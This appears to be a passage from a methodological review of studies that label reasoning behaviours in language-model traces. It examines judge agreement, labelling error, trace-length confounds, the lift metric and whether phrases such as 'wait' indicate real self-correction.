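Four studies report the following figures. Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that the model finds, and a perfect score is 1.

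| Study | Comparison | Amount labelled | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nyandwi and colleagues | GPT-4o and three other models | 600 traces | Mean kappa 0.46–0.56 |
| Same | GPT-4o and a manual check | 120 traces, 720 decisions | Kappa 0.902 |
| *ReasoningFlow* (Lee and colleagues) | Two people per trace, steps | 1,657 steps | Alpha 0.885 |
| Same | Two people per trace, links | 122,630 pairs of steps | Alpha 0.919 |
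| Same | Gemini models and the manual labels | 31 traces | F1 0.865 for steps, 0.646 for links |
| Huang and colleagues | Three people | 92 segments | Fleiss' kappa 0.790 |
| Same | Two people | 3,943 segments | Cohen's kappa 0.57 |
| Zoumpoulidi and colleagues | Two people | 1,633 steps | Kappa 0.893 |
| Same | Llama-3.3-70B and each person | 1,633 steps | Kappa 0.917 and 0.913 |

In the study by Nyandwi and colleagues, GPT-4o agreed only moderately with DeepSeek-V3 and two Gemini models, yet it matched the manual check on 95.1% of decisions. This is partly because the manual check covered six behaviours central to the paper's argument, while the comparison between models covered all the behaviours. Agreement between models was better than average on some of the central behaviours, with a kappa of 0.71–0.79 for acknowledging uncertainty, and lower on more ambiguous ones such as self-awareness.

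The way of calculating kappa probably matters too. An agreement of 95.1% gives a kappa of 0.902 only if chance agreement is 50%, which is what one would expect from pooling all 720 decisions, with yeses and noes about equally common. Pooling can make judges look much more reliable than they are. Suppose two judges ignore the traces but know that planning is common and backtracking is rare, so each randomly marks planning in 95% of traces and backtracking in 5%. Their kappa would be about zero within each behaviour but 0.81 over the pooled decisions. The manual check was surely better than that, since 95.1% agreement is hard to reach by knowing only how common each behaviour is. But 0.902 isn't comparable with an average of kappas calculated separately for each behaviour, and it doesn't show how reliable the label is for any one behaviour.

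Another possible cause is that people are more likely to accept a label already in front of them than to choose it unprompted. This may partly explain why Lee and colleagues' Gemini annotators scored 0.646 on links when compared with labels that people had made independently, but 0.869 when the researchers corrected 30 automatic annotations. The traces were different, so some of the improvement may have other causes, but correcting the model's own labels is clearly a weaker test. Even the 0.646 may be slightly too high, since the researchers picked the best-scoring models on those 31 traces and used earlier disagreements about the same traces to improve the instructions.

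Agreement among the human annotators in *ReasoningFlow* is impressive, particularly on links. Roughly 98% of step pairs have no link, so percent agreement would have been high even if the annotators had never drawn the same link, but alpha corrects for this. However, the annotators were four of the researchers who developed the scheme, and people who know it only from its written guidelines might agree less.

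Huang and colleagues' results suggest that agreement can fall when annotators move from a small test to the real sample. In the test, three annotators gave the same label to 70 of 92 segments (76%). In the main sample, two of them agreed on only 68.6% of 3,943 segments, even though agreement should be easier with fewer annotators. The test traces averaged about 12 segments, against 38 in the main sample, so they may have had fewer of the long passages in which a model revises and checks at the same time. The researchers settled the 1,240 disagreements by adding a third annotator's label and then discussing them. This probably improved the final labels, but another team might have settled many of the disagreements differently.

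For Bloom's levels, Llama-3.3-70B agreed with each human slightly more than the humans agreed with each other. This is good evidence that it can apply the common labels, but almost no evidence that it can apply Creating, which makes up less than 1% of the steps from every model. A sample of 1,633 steps would contain perhaps a handful of Creating steps, and a judge could mislabel them all with hardly any effect on the overall kappa.

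### How labelling errors change a rate

Agreement doesn't show how far a rate is from the truth. For that, researchers need two other numbers, which they can estimate by comparing the judge with careful human labels. Sensitivity is the share of traces with the behaviour that the judge marks as having it. Specificity is the share of traces without the behaviour that the judge marks as lacking it. If the true rate is *p*, the sensitivity is *s* and the specificity is *c*, the observed rate will be:

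$$r = ps + (1-p)(1-c)$$

If a behaviour is present in 5% of one model's traces and 30% of another's, a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 will produce observed rates of 14% and 34%. In the first model, it correctly marks 4.5% of traces and wrongly marks another 9.5%. In the second, it correctly marks 27% and wrongly marks another 7%. The behaviour is six times as common in the second model but appears only 2.4 times as common.

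The error is largest for rare behaviours because the judge can make a false positive in every trace that lacks the behaviour, and most do. About two-thirds of the traces marked for the first model don't contain the behaviour. Very common behaviours are undercounted instead, so a true rate of 95% would appear as 86%. These errors therefore make models look more alike than they are.

If researchers know the judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can solve the equation for the true rate:

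$$p = \frac{r + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

This turns 14% back into 5%, but the two numbers it uses are hard to estimate for a rare behaviour. If 12 of the 120 traces in a validation sample contain the behaviour, the sensitivity estimate depends on those 12 alone. A judge that finds it in 11 of them has an estimated sensitivity of 92%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to nearly 100%. A better validation sample would include extra traces in which the behaviour is likely, with the results weighted to correct for the oversampling.

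The correction also works only if the judge is equally accurate on every group of traces, which may not be true when the groups differ in style. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 10%, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both. Its specificity is 0.95 for the first model, which has a plain style, and 0.80 for the second, which often writes "wait" and "maybe". The observed rates would be 13.5% and 27%, so the second model would seem to show the behaviour twice as often. Researchers comparing reasoning models with instruct models, or models with people, should therefore validate the judge separately on each group.

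### Errors that agreement and random noise don't reveal

Suppose that in 100 traces, the model carries out a check in 30 and writes "let me double-check" without checking anything in another 20. Under the guidelines, only the first 30 count. If two judges also count the phrase alone, they will mark the same 50 traces and agree perfectly (a kappa of 1), but the presence rate will be 50% instead of 30%.

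Nyandwi and colleagues used judges from different companies, which helps with errors peculiar to one model. This helps less with errors that come from the guidelines, because every judge applies the same faulty definition. Models trained on similar text may also make the same mistake of labelling a sentence as a correction because it begins with "wait". Human annotators can share mistakes too, particularly if they trained together.

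Nyandwi and colleagues also tested how labelling errors would affect their results. They randomly reversed 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the labels, 1,000 times at each level, and recalculated the lift of each behaviour (the accuracy of traces with the behaviour minus that of traces without it). The lifts shrank but stayed in nearly the same order. In the text models, the lift of confidence calibration fell from 0.80 to 0.48 when 20% of the labels were reversed, and acknowledging uncertainty ranked last in every trial. The exception was hypothesis testing, whose lift was only 0.01 before any labels were reversed and kept its sign in 71% of trials.

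This shows that the ranking doesn't depend on a few hundred careless labels. But that result was almost certain in advance, because randomly reversing labels weakens every association and the sample contains more than 8,000 responses from text models. Unlike random reversals, systematic bias in the judge could create an association where none exists. For example, the judge might give more favourable labels to well-written traces or mistake hesitant phrasing for a reasoning behaviour. Nyandwi and colleagues acknowledge that such bias remains possible.

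Researchers can test for such bias by changing a trace in a way that shouldn't affect the label. They could add "wait, let me double-check" without a check after it, or delete the phrase and leave the check in place. If the labels change with the phrase, the judge is responding to wording. This test needs only a few traces, and it would detect the error in the example above, which measuring agreement between judges could not.

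### Why longer traces show more behaviours

Even perfect labels can produce a misleading presence rate when traces differ in length. Suppose every paragraph has a 5% chance of containing a check, whichever model wrote it. The chance that a trace of *n* paragraphs contains at least one is:

$$P = 1 - (1 - 0.05)^n$$

If each paragraph of a trace has an independent 5% chance of containing a check, the chance that the trace contains at least one is 40% for a trace of 10 paragraphs and 95% for one of 60. A model that writes the longer traces appears to check its work more than twice as often, although it is no more likely to check in any given paragraph.

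Traces differ enough in length to distort presence rates. On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, Nyandwi and colleagues found self-correction in 54.6% of the reasoning models' traces and 12.5% of the instruct models'. If both groups corrected themselves equally often per paragraph, the whole gap would appear if the reasoning models' traces were about six times as long.

*Cognitive Foundations* adjusts for length by dividing each trace's contribution by the logarithm of its length. This has only a modest effect because logarithms grow slowly. At 300 characters a paragraph, the two example traces have 3,000 and 18,000 characters, and the logarithm of the second number is only 1.22 times that of the first. The adjustment therefore reduces the ratio between the two rates from 2.4 to 1.9. The example assumes no real difference between the models, so the adjustment should have reduced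 the ratio to 1.

The size of the remaining error depends on how common the behaviour is:

| Chance per paragraph | Rate, 10 paragraphs | Rate, 60 paragraphs | Ratio | Ratio after adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10% | 45% | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| 5% | 40% | 95% | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 89% | Nearly 100% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 50% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The adjustment is too small for rare behaviours and too large for common ones, where it makes the model with longer traces look worse. It also depends on the unit of length. If researchers measured length in paragraphs, the adjusted ratio in the second row would be 1.3, because the logarithm of 60 is 1.78 times that of 10.

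These figures assume that paragraphs are independent. In real traces, one check often leads to another, and a model might write several in a row and then none for a long time. Presence would then still rise with length, but more slowly than the formula predicts. Even so, a single logarithm can't fit all 28 elements, which range from very rare to almost universal.

*Cognitive Foundations* also compares the models' traces with transcripts of people thinking aloud as they solve problems, and trace length affects that comparison. After the adjustment, 25 of the 28 elements are more common in the models' traces, and the researchers conclude that models use them more densely. In the one pair of traces they print side by side, the person used 285 words and the model 744. If both had a 5% chance of showing an element in every 50 words, its presence rate would be 25% for the person and 53% for the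 model, and after the adjustment the model's rate would still be about 1.9 times the person's. If that pair is typical, the remaining effect of length could account for a good part of the apparent difference in density. It can't easily explain why two elements, context awareness and self-awareness, were more common in people, because shorter traces give an element fewer chances to appear. The difference in self-awareness is small, though, with mean scores of 0.86 for people and 0.80 for models, and a judge that was slightly more generous to first-person speech could have produced it.

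### Comparing ways to correct for length

To compare traces of similar length, Nyandwi and colleagues sorted responses into five equal groups by word count and compared reasoning and instruct models within each group. Among the text-only models, self-correction, hypothesis testing and acknowledging uncertainty were more common in reasoning models in every group except the shortest. Among the models that also take images, self-correction was more common in reasoning models in four of the five groups, hypothesis testing in three and acknowledging uncertainty in all five. Length therefore explains some of the gap between reasoning and instruct models, but probably not all of it.

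Grouping by length has an advantage over the logarithm because it makes no assumption about how presence grows with length. But the groups are wide, and reasoning models may still have longer traces within each one, especially in the top group, which has no upper limit. Traces of equal length may also come from very different problems. An instruct model might write 1,000 words only when a problem is hard, while a reasoning model might write that much about an easy one. Correcting a mistake also makes a trace longer, so holding length constant can remove part of the behaviour that researchers want to measure.

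Reporting the share of steps with each label avoids some of these problems, because a longer trace doesn't automatically have a higher share. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues do this for Bloom's levels. Evaluating accounts for 18.6% of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning steps and 25.6% of those from the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They also divide each trace into ten equal parts and calculate the shares in each part. Evaluating becomes more common towards the end of most models' traces, which a presence rate wouldn't show.

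Researchers still have to decide how to average these shares. Suppose one trace has 5 checks in 10 steps and another has 9 in 90. Pooling the steps gives a rate of 14%, which describes a typical step, while averaging the two traces' rates gives 30%, which describes a typical trace. Papers need to state which they use. Presence is a better measure than a per-step rate for behaviours that a model needs only once. For example, a plan at the start of a trace might take up 5% of the steps in a short solution and 0.5% in a long one, even though the long one is no less planned.

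The third option is allocation, which *Cognitive Foundations* calculates by dividing an element's presence score by the total for all 28 elements in the trace. Allocation partly depends on trace length, although the paper describes it as independent of length. Each score has a maximum of 2, so an element that appears 50 times counts no more than one that appears clearly once. If a short trace clearly shows five elements, including verification, each gets 20%. If a longer trace clearly shows those five and 15 others, each gets 5%, so verification's share falls even if the longer trace contains many more checks.

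A behaviour's allocation can also rise without the behaviour becoming more common. In the human transcripts, metacognitive controls (the five elements for monitoring and directing one's own reasoning) take up 17% of the reasoning when the answer is correct and 25% when it is wrong. But the mean scores for these five elements add up to 3.72 in the correct transcripts and 3.44 in the wrong ones. Their share grew because most other elements declined more, including logical coherence, which fell from 1.81 to 1.02. Self-awareness barely changed, from 0.82 to 0.88, but someone who read only the allocations might conclude that people monitored themselves much more when they were going wrong.

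The best measure depends on the behaviour. A presence rate within length groups suits behaviours that a trace either has or lacks, such as planning, while a count per step or per thousand words suits behaviours that can recur, such as checking. Publishing the raw counts and trace lengths would let readers calculate both.

### Behaviours that are already common

A presence rate can't exceed 100%, so a nearly universal behaviour can hardly become more common. Nyandwi and colleagues count a behaviour as amplified in reasoning models if it is at least three times as common there as in the comparison models. A behaviour found in more than a third of the comparison models' traces can't meet this threshold. On the three text benchmarks, five of the six behaviours they describe as largely unchanged are too common to meet it. Planning, for instance, appears in 92.3% of the instruct models' traces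 on MATH-500.

The ceiling doesn't explain every unchanged rate, since some of those behaviours were well below it and still didn't become more common. Confidence calibration (expressing confidence that matches the strength of the reasoning) appeared in 67.9% of the instruct models' traces on MATH-500 and 66.1% of the reasoning models'. Planning, however, may have improved even though its rate was "largely unchanged", because a vague plan and a detailed one get the same yes-or-no label.

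The three-level scores in *Cognitive Foundations* have a similar limit. Models average 1.90 out of 2 for logical coherence, and their correct traces score only 0.18 higher than their incorrect ones, compared with a gap of 0.79 in people. The researchers suggest that models write coherent text even when their reasoning has failed. The maximum score of 2 can't explain the small gap on its own, because the incorrect traces could have scored much lower. But a three-level rubric may miss a single contradiction in a long trace, and one contradiction can make the answer wrong. Counting contradictions would better test whether the incorrect traces are as coherent as their scores suggest.

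### The mix of problems

An overall presence rate also depends on which problems the models were given. In *Cognitive Foundations*, 47% of the problems are algorithmic and 27% ask for factual recall, so an average over all the problems mostly describes those two types. The text data has 539 less structured problems, such as dilemmas and design tasks, while the image and audio data have only nine each. A difference in presence rates between a text model and an audio model could therefore come from the problems rather than the models.

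The mix of tasks in a sample can change the overall share a lot. Huang and colleagues report Verification shares of 34.3% for code generation and 4.8% for bug fixing. At those rates, a sample with 90% of its segments from code generation and 10% from bug fixing would have an overall share of about 31%. With the proportions reversed, the share would be about 8%, although the behaviour within each task would be the same. Similarly, when Lee and colleagues plotted the patterns of steps and links in *ReasoningFlow*, traces grouped mainly by task and less by model.

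Giving every model the same problems prevents the mix of problems from distorting comparisons between models. Nyandwi and colleagues did so within each benchmark, and *Cognitive Foundations* had people and models solve the same 30 problems, ten each of three types. The rates still apply only to that mix, so researchers should report them separately for each type of problem. If they want a single figure, they can weight the types by how often they expect each to come up in use.

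## Do the behaviours that appear more often go with better answers?

Reasoning models correct themselves more often than instruct models, and on several benchmarks they also get more answers right. Self-correction might explain the better answers, but a behaviour can also become common because the training data contained many examples of it, or because it tends to appear on problems that are hard for the model. In those cases, counting it would do little to explain why the answers improved.

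### Teaching a model to backtrack

The best evidence that these behaviours help comes from training experiments. Gandhi and colleagues trained two base models (models that have only been pretrained) of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning on the number game Countdown. Both started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy began to climb. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

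Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama before the training, and its verification and backtracking increased as its accuracy did. Gandhi and colleagues suspected that Qwen improved because it already used these behaviours, since a model that never backtracks can't be rewarded for backtracking.

To test this, they "primed" Llama by fine-tuning it on Countdown solutions before the reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the solutions to display backtracking alone, backtracking with one of the other three behaviours, or all four. After priming, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Two control sets displayed none of the behaviours, one with empty chains of thought and the other with placeholder tokens that matched the length of the all-behaviours traces. Llama reached only about 30–35% with either, so extra length alone doesn't explain the improvement.

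Llama did equally well when every solution in the priming set was wrong, as long as the solutions displayed the right behaviours. But a wrong Countdown solution can still contain a lot of good reasoning. It might get every sum right, reject several totals that miss the target, and then settle on a wrong one. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model could learn equally well from examples that backtrack at random.

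The priming data came from the same game as the test, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried a broader source. They sorted documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, into a set rich in the four behaviours and a set with very few. A language model rewrote both sets, each 8.3 million tokens long, in the same question-thought-answer format. Llama caught up with Qwen after further pretraining on the first set but improved little after the second. The second set is a better control than placeholder tokens because it also contains real mathematics, although pages that show backtracking may cover different topics or harder problems.

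The experiments can't show which behaviours matter most. Every successful Countdown set included backtracking, so it isn't clear whether verification would have worked without it. Subgoal setting and backward chaining became rarer during training when Llama had learned all four behaviours, but each persisted when Llama had learned only that behaviour and backtracking. A useful behaviour can therefore decline because the model has alternatives. Countdown also rewards trying many combinations, and Gandhi and colleagues expect other tasks to favour other behaviours.

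They do make a good case that a small model learns more from reinforcement learning if it already backtracks. But this doesn't imply that a trained model's answers are better in the traces where it backtracks.

### Where the reflective phrases come from

DeepSeek's "aha moment" encouraged the idea that reinforcement learning creates reflection. *SRPO* (2025), a report on another training method, describes a similar pattern. It counts responses containing words for rechecking ("double check"), hesitation ("wait", "maybe") or exploring alternatives ("another way"), and interprets their gradual increase during training as a sign that the model was learning to verify its own work. But the list of hesitation words includes "but", which most long responses will contain, so the count would rise if the responses simply got longer.

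Such phrases also appear before reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that DeepSeek turned into R1-Zero, on 500 maths questions and found that it already wrote "Aha" and "wait". R1-Zero wrote such phrases more often, but they didn't necessarily go with higher accuracy. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested models at several points during pretraining by giving them reasoning that led to a wrong answer, followed by "Wait,". Some still found the right answer. This shows that models can learn to use such a cue before reinforcement learning, but not that they would have written it themselves.

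Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. In 18 cases, developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that hardly ever wrote it. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of the 18 models still wrote "wait" fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. Other reflective openings, such as "hmm" and "let me check", didn't replace it. By contrast, 13 of 14 models that developers had fine-tuned on reasoning traces picked the word up from them.

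These five cases show how loosely the word and accuracy are connected:

| Model | Training | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning, base without the word | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | Same (the one exception) | 71.2% → 79.0% | Under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on R1's traces | 35.8% → 89.5% | Under 0.01 → 3.25 |
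| OLMo-3-7B RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning, base with the word | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, taught to write "Wait" | Reinforcement learning | 41.0% → 77.6% | 7.52 → 0 |

The first gain is partly an artefact, because the base model scores poorly with the prompt template that Kou and colleagues used. The last row is the most informative, and shows a model that they fine-tuned on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with "Wait", then trained with reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the word disappeared and accuracy nearly doubled. The word also almost disappeared when they allowed much longer responses, so the length limit doesn't explain its disappearance.

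None of this contradicts Gandhi and colleagues, who measured behaviours rather than words. A model can check a sum without writing "wait", and Kou and colleagues acknowledge that their counts would miss such a check. But a rise in reflective words after training is poor evidence that the model has learned to reflect, particularly if nobody measured how often the base model used them.

Using a language model as a judge doesn't automatically solve this problem. Kou and colleagues had a panel of experts label 60 sentences written by OLMo-3 before and after reinforcement learning. By the panel's labels, the rate of revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. One language-model judge's labels also showed a rise, but another's showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, mainly because it labelled many of the base model's sentences as revisions when the experts did not. Sixty sentences are too few to estimate the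 rates precisely, but they show that the choice of judge can reverse a measured trend.

Two studies of vision-language models measured how often reflective responses were correct. *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025) compared Qwen2.5-VL with two models trained with reinforcement learning. "Aha" expressions were nearly twice as frequent in one of these, MM-EUREKA, as in Qwen2.5-VL, but responses containing them were correct 18.7% of the time, against 20.2% for Qwen2.5-VL. The difference is small, and the models may have used the expressions on different problems. In one training run in *Rethinking RL Scaling for Vision Language Models* (2025), reflection became more common, but the share of reflective responses that were correct stayed at 20–30%. Most of the improvement came from responses without reflection.

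### What is common and what predicts a correct answer

Nyandwi and colleagues studied this question on a larger scale. Their 15,282 labelled traces cover six benchmarks, three for text models and three for models that also take images. They ranked each behaviour *b* by its lift:

$$\text{Lift}(b) = P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ present}) - P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ absent})$$

The table compares each behaviour's lift, in percentage points, with its presence rates on MATH-500.

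| Behaviour | Reasoning models | Instruct models | Lift, text models | Lift, image models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge alignment (using the right concepts) | 78.9% | 74.4% | +80.3 | +53.7 |
| Confidence calibration | 66.1% | 67.9% | +79.6 | +72.2 |
| Self-awareness | 52.6% | 36.8% | +52.7 | +62.0 |
| Goal tracking | 80.4% | 81.7% | +52.5 | +30.6 |
| Evidence citation | 86.1% | 91.2% | +49.1 | +34.9 |
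| Planning | 91.2% | 92.3% | +26.3 | +6.6 |
| Self-correction | 54.6% | 12.5% | +12.4 | +20.1 |
| Hypothesis testing | 42.8% | 12.8% | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Acknowledging uncertainty | 43.5% | 8.1% | −13.9 | −16.1 |

The three behaviours that are much more common in reasoning models have some of the lowest lifts. Confidence calibration is about equally common in both groups, but text models were right in 99.6% of traces with it and 20.0% of those without it. Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that training makes the wrong behaviours more common, and they recommend rewarding calibrated confidence and appropriate use of knowledge.

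The presence rates compare finished models, which may differ in more than one stage of training. Two versions of OLMo-3-7B allow a cleaner comparison, because they share a base model and had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The version that was fine-tuned as a reasoning model corrected itself in 34.5% of traces, compared with 1.0% for the version fine-tuned as an instruct model. This fits the finding by Kou and colleagues that reflective wording often comes in with fine-tuning data.

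Models that show more of these behaviours don't always score higher. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects, reasoning models corrected themselves in 44.5% of traces and instruct models in 7.1%, but their accuracy was almost the same (51.4% and 51.5%). On the logic benchmark LogiQA2, the instruct models corrected themselves far less often than the reasoning models but were more accurate (58.4% against 54.1%).

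### How a useful behaviour can have a low lift

A behaviour that appears more often on hard problems can go with worse answers without causing them, just as people who take painkillers are in more pain than people who don't. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones right, whether or not it expresses doubt, and it expresses doubt on 20 of 100 easy problems and 80 of 100 hard ones. It is then right in 50 of the 100 traces with doubt (18 easy and 32 hard) and 80 of the 100 without. The lift is −30 points, although doubt made no difference to any answer.

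Nyandwi and colleagues removed this effect by comparing the accuracy of traces with and without each behaviour on the same problem. They had Qwen3-4B answer 250 MATH-500 problems eight times each. The figures below are for the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, next to the ordinary lift for all the text reasoning models.

| Behaviour | Ordinary lift | Same-question difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence calibration | +76.2 | +30.5 |
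| Self-correction | +16.5 | +26.7 |
| Hypothesis testing | +0.6 | +4.8 |
| Acknowledging uncertainty | −14.5 | +0.6 |

Nyandwi and colleagues say this confirms their ranking, and the four behaviours do keep the same order. But the gap between calibration and self-correction shrinks from about 60 points to 4, and the confidence intervals for the two overlap. Doubt is no longer associated with wrong answers, which suggests that reasoning models express doubt on hard problems and that the doubt itself does little harm. Some of the change may come from using one model and one benchmark, but the results still don't support treating self-correction as a weak sign of a correct answer.

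Even traces for the same question can differ in whether they contain an early mistake, and a mistake gives the model something to correct. Kou and colleagues tested the effect of mistakes on OLMo-3 by giving it partial solutions, some correct and some with an arithmetic error inserted. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote "wait" within two sentences in 73.7% of continuations from a faulty solution and 25.4% of those from a correct one. Traces that contain "wait" are therefore more likely than others to include an earlier mistake.

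A fairer test of self-correction looks only at traces in which something went wrong. Among 4,778 traces with at least one reasoning failure, Nyandwi and colleagues found that accuracy was 39 points higher when the model corrected itself. On MATH-500, reasoning models reached the right answer in 40.8% of such traces, compared with 17.8% for instruct models. On LogiQA2, instruct models did better, with 24.5% compared with 11.1% for reasoning models. The judge that looked for failures was given the right answer, so these figures are suggestive at best.

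### How a label can have a high lift by definition

The lift of confidence calibration looks too high. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of ten days and it rains on seven, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, even though three days were dry. Calibrated reasoners should also be wrong fairly often, but express less confidence when they have less reason for it. A trace that ends "I can't justify this, so B is only my best guess" should count as calibrated under Nyandwi and colleagues' definition, even if the correct answer is C.

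The judge almost never labelled wrong traces as calibrated, even when they expressed doubt. It found calibration in 0.6% of the text models' wrong traces (fewer than 20 of roughly 3,150) and expressed doubt in 30.8%, so at least 98% of the wrong traces with doubt were not labelled calibrated. The judge was right about some of these, for instance if the model hesitated midway and then stated a wrong answer with complete certainty, but it would be surprising if it was right about nearly all of them.

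One likely cause is that the judge had the correct answer. Its output format also required it to record whether the trace had reached the right conclusion before recording anything about calibration, so that verdict was already written when it chose the later labels.

This could produce a large measured lift even when the true lift is zero. Suppose 60 of 100 correct traces and 60 of 100 wrong traces are well calibrated. If knowing the answer leads the judge to withhold the label from 54 of the 60 calibrated wrong traces, 60 of the 66 labelled traces will be correct (91%), against 40 of the 134 unlabelled traces (30%). The measured lift would be 61 points.

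The definition is another cause. The judge marks a confident trace as calibrated if its reasoning is strong, so for any trace that ends confidently, the label grades the reasoning. Nyandwi and colleagues also label whether each step follows logically. That label has a lift of 69.9 points, which is unsurprising because valid reasoning tends to produce right answers. Knowledge alignment has the same problem because a trace fails if it applies the wrong knowledge. The labels for self-correction, hypothesis testing and acknowledging uncertainty only require the model to write a certain kind of passage. Much of the ranking may therefore reflect the difference between labels that grade the reasoning and labels that describe it.

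In the results for images, mentioning what is in the picture has a lift of −3.3 points, while describing the picture accurately has a lift of +60.9. Nyandwi and colleagues argue from this that the quality of a behaviour matters more than its presence. That is reasonable, but developers who train models already knew that accurate descriptions were better than inaccurate ones.

The lift for self-awareness is harder to explain by the definition alone, because a trace only has to note that something can't be determined from the information given. Such notes should be rare on MATH-500, where problems normally supply all the information needed, yet the judge found self-awareness in 52.6% of the reasoning models' traces. The judge may have applied the label to traces that seemed thoughtful in general. If so, knowledge of the correct answer could have inflated this lift too.

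### Do the checks rule this out?

Nyandwi and colleagues checked whether the calibration label merely reflected a correct answer by looking at lucky guesses, where the answer is right but the reasoning is wrong. Among text models, the judge found calibration in 3.4% of lucky guesses and 95.9% of traces with sound reasoning. This is good evidence that the judge wasn't simply labelling traces as calibrated because their answers were correct. But the calibration label still isn't independent of the judgement about reasoning, because a confident trace with bad reasoning is overconfident by definition, and the same judge assessed both the reasoning and the confidence in the same response.

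Comparing answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty, but information about which of the eight answers are right can still influence the judge's labels. Nyandwi and colleagues also trained probes that predicted several of the labels from Qwen3-4B's activations better than chance, so the labels are unlikely to be arbitrary. But the activations may contain information about whether a solution is going well, and a probe could use that information to predict a label that really just marks good reasoning.

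They found nearly the same ranking in seven frontier models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where accuracy was 99.9% with calibration and 22.0% without it. This makes it less likely that the result is limited to small models, but repeating the study would also reproduce any bias in how the labels were defined.

A more direct test would be to remove both the reference answer and the model's final answer, then have the judge relabel the same traces for calibration alone. If calibration's lift fell from 80 points to 20, most of the original lift would have come from the judge's access to the answers. A small change would be harder to interpret, because a capable judge can solve many of the problems itself and could still identify the wrong traces.

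Hiding the answer wouldn't fix the definition of calibration. A judge could instead rate only how confident the wording of each trace sounds, from 0% to 100%, and researchers could then check whether about 70% of the traces rated 70% are correct. This is what calibration usually means in statistics. The measure applies to groups of answers, so it wouldn't produce a lift for individual traces, but it would show whether reasoning models are better calibrated than instruct models.

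### Changing behaviours with a prompt

If the high-lift behaviours cause correct answers, asking a model for them should raise its accuracy. Nyandwi and colleagues tested this with the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B. In one prompt, they told the model to match its confidence to the strength of its reasoning, identify the relevant concepts, and recognise when it lacked information. In another, they told it to express doubt at every step, even when it was fairly confident.

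| Benchmark | High-lift prompt | No added prompt | Doubt prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 90.6% | 84.8% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro, maths questions | 62.0% | 58.4% | 46.3% |
| GPQA | 49.8% | 49.1% | 45.6% |

The high-lift prompt did best on all three benchmarks, although the differences on GPQA weren't statistically significant. A gain of 5.8 points on MATH-500 from a prompt alone is useful, but it's much less clear that the gain came from the behaviours the prompt requested.

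On MATH-500, self-awareness, one of the prompt's three targets, fell from 49.0% to 45.6%. Calibration rose only from 58.6% to 62.0%, and that increase could be a result of the higher accuracy. In the main study, the judge found calibration in 82.0% of the reasoning models' correct traces and 1.0% of their wrong ones. At those rates, 5.8 more correct answers in every 100 would raise the share of traces with calibration by about 4.7 points, even if the model expressed its confidence exactly as before. Knowledge alignment rose by 8.0 points, more than the 4.4 expected from the same calculation, so the prompt may have had a real effect on that behaviour.

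The largest change was in acknowledging uncertainty, which fell from 55.0% to 33.8% even though the prompt didn't target it directly. The model may have done better because it spent less of its trace hesitating, or because any instruction to reason carefully would have helped. The result from the doubt prompt doesn't show which explanation is right, because that prompt made the model express doubt it had no reason for, and spontaneous doubt may work differently. Nyandwi and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and accept that it can't isolate the effect of one behaviour. A follow-up could use eight prompts, one for each combination of the three targets, including a neutral prompt of similar length with none of them.

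*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* describes a different kind of prompt, based on how behaviours are ordered and connected in successful traces. In successful traces about dilemmas, for example, the model first identifies the competing positions, then proposes ways to resolve the conflict and works out the consequences of each. The researchers turned such patterns into step-by-step guidance for each type of problem. This guidance raised the strongest models' accuracy by 9.7 points on ill-structured problems, which lack a clear method or a single right answer, and by 18.8 points on dilemmas.

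Weaker models lost accuracy with the same kind of guidance, so the average benefit across models is smaller than these figures suggest. The researchers conclude that strong models have abilities they use only when prompted. That is plausible, but the guidance changes several behaviours and their order together, and it gives the model a plan for the problem. On a dilemma, accuracy depends on how a grader judges an open-ended response, and the grader may prefer one that sets out the positions, options and consequences in a clear order. Removing one step of the guidance at a time would help identify which behaviours matter, and shuffling the steps would show whether their order matters.

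## Does a labelled step change the answer?

A prompt that changes several behaviours at once can't show which of them matters. To test whether one step changed the answer, researchers delete it, alter it, or have the model write something else in its place, and then see what the model does next.

### Three ways to test a step

In the earlier trace, a model computes 17 × 24 = 408 and then checks the result with 240 + 168. In a deletion test, researchers give the model its own trace without the check. In an alteration test, they might change the check's total to 418. If the model then answers 418, it was using the number in the check. In a resampling test, they compare continuations from just before the check with continuations from just after it.

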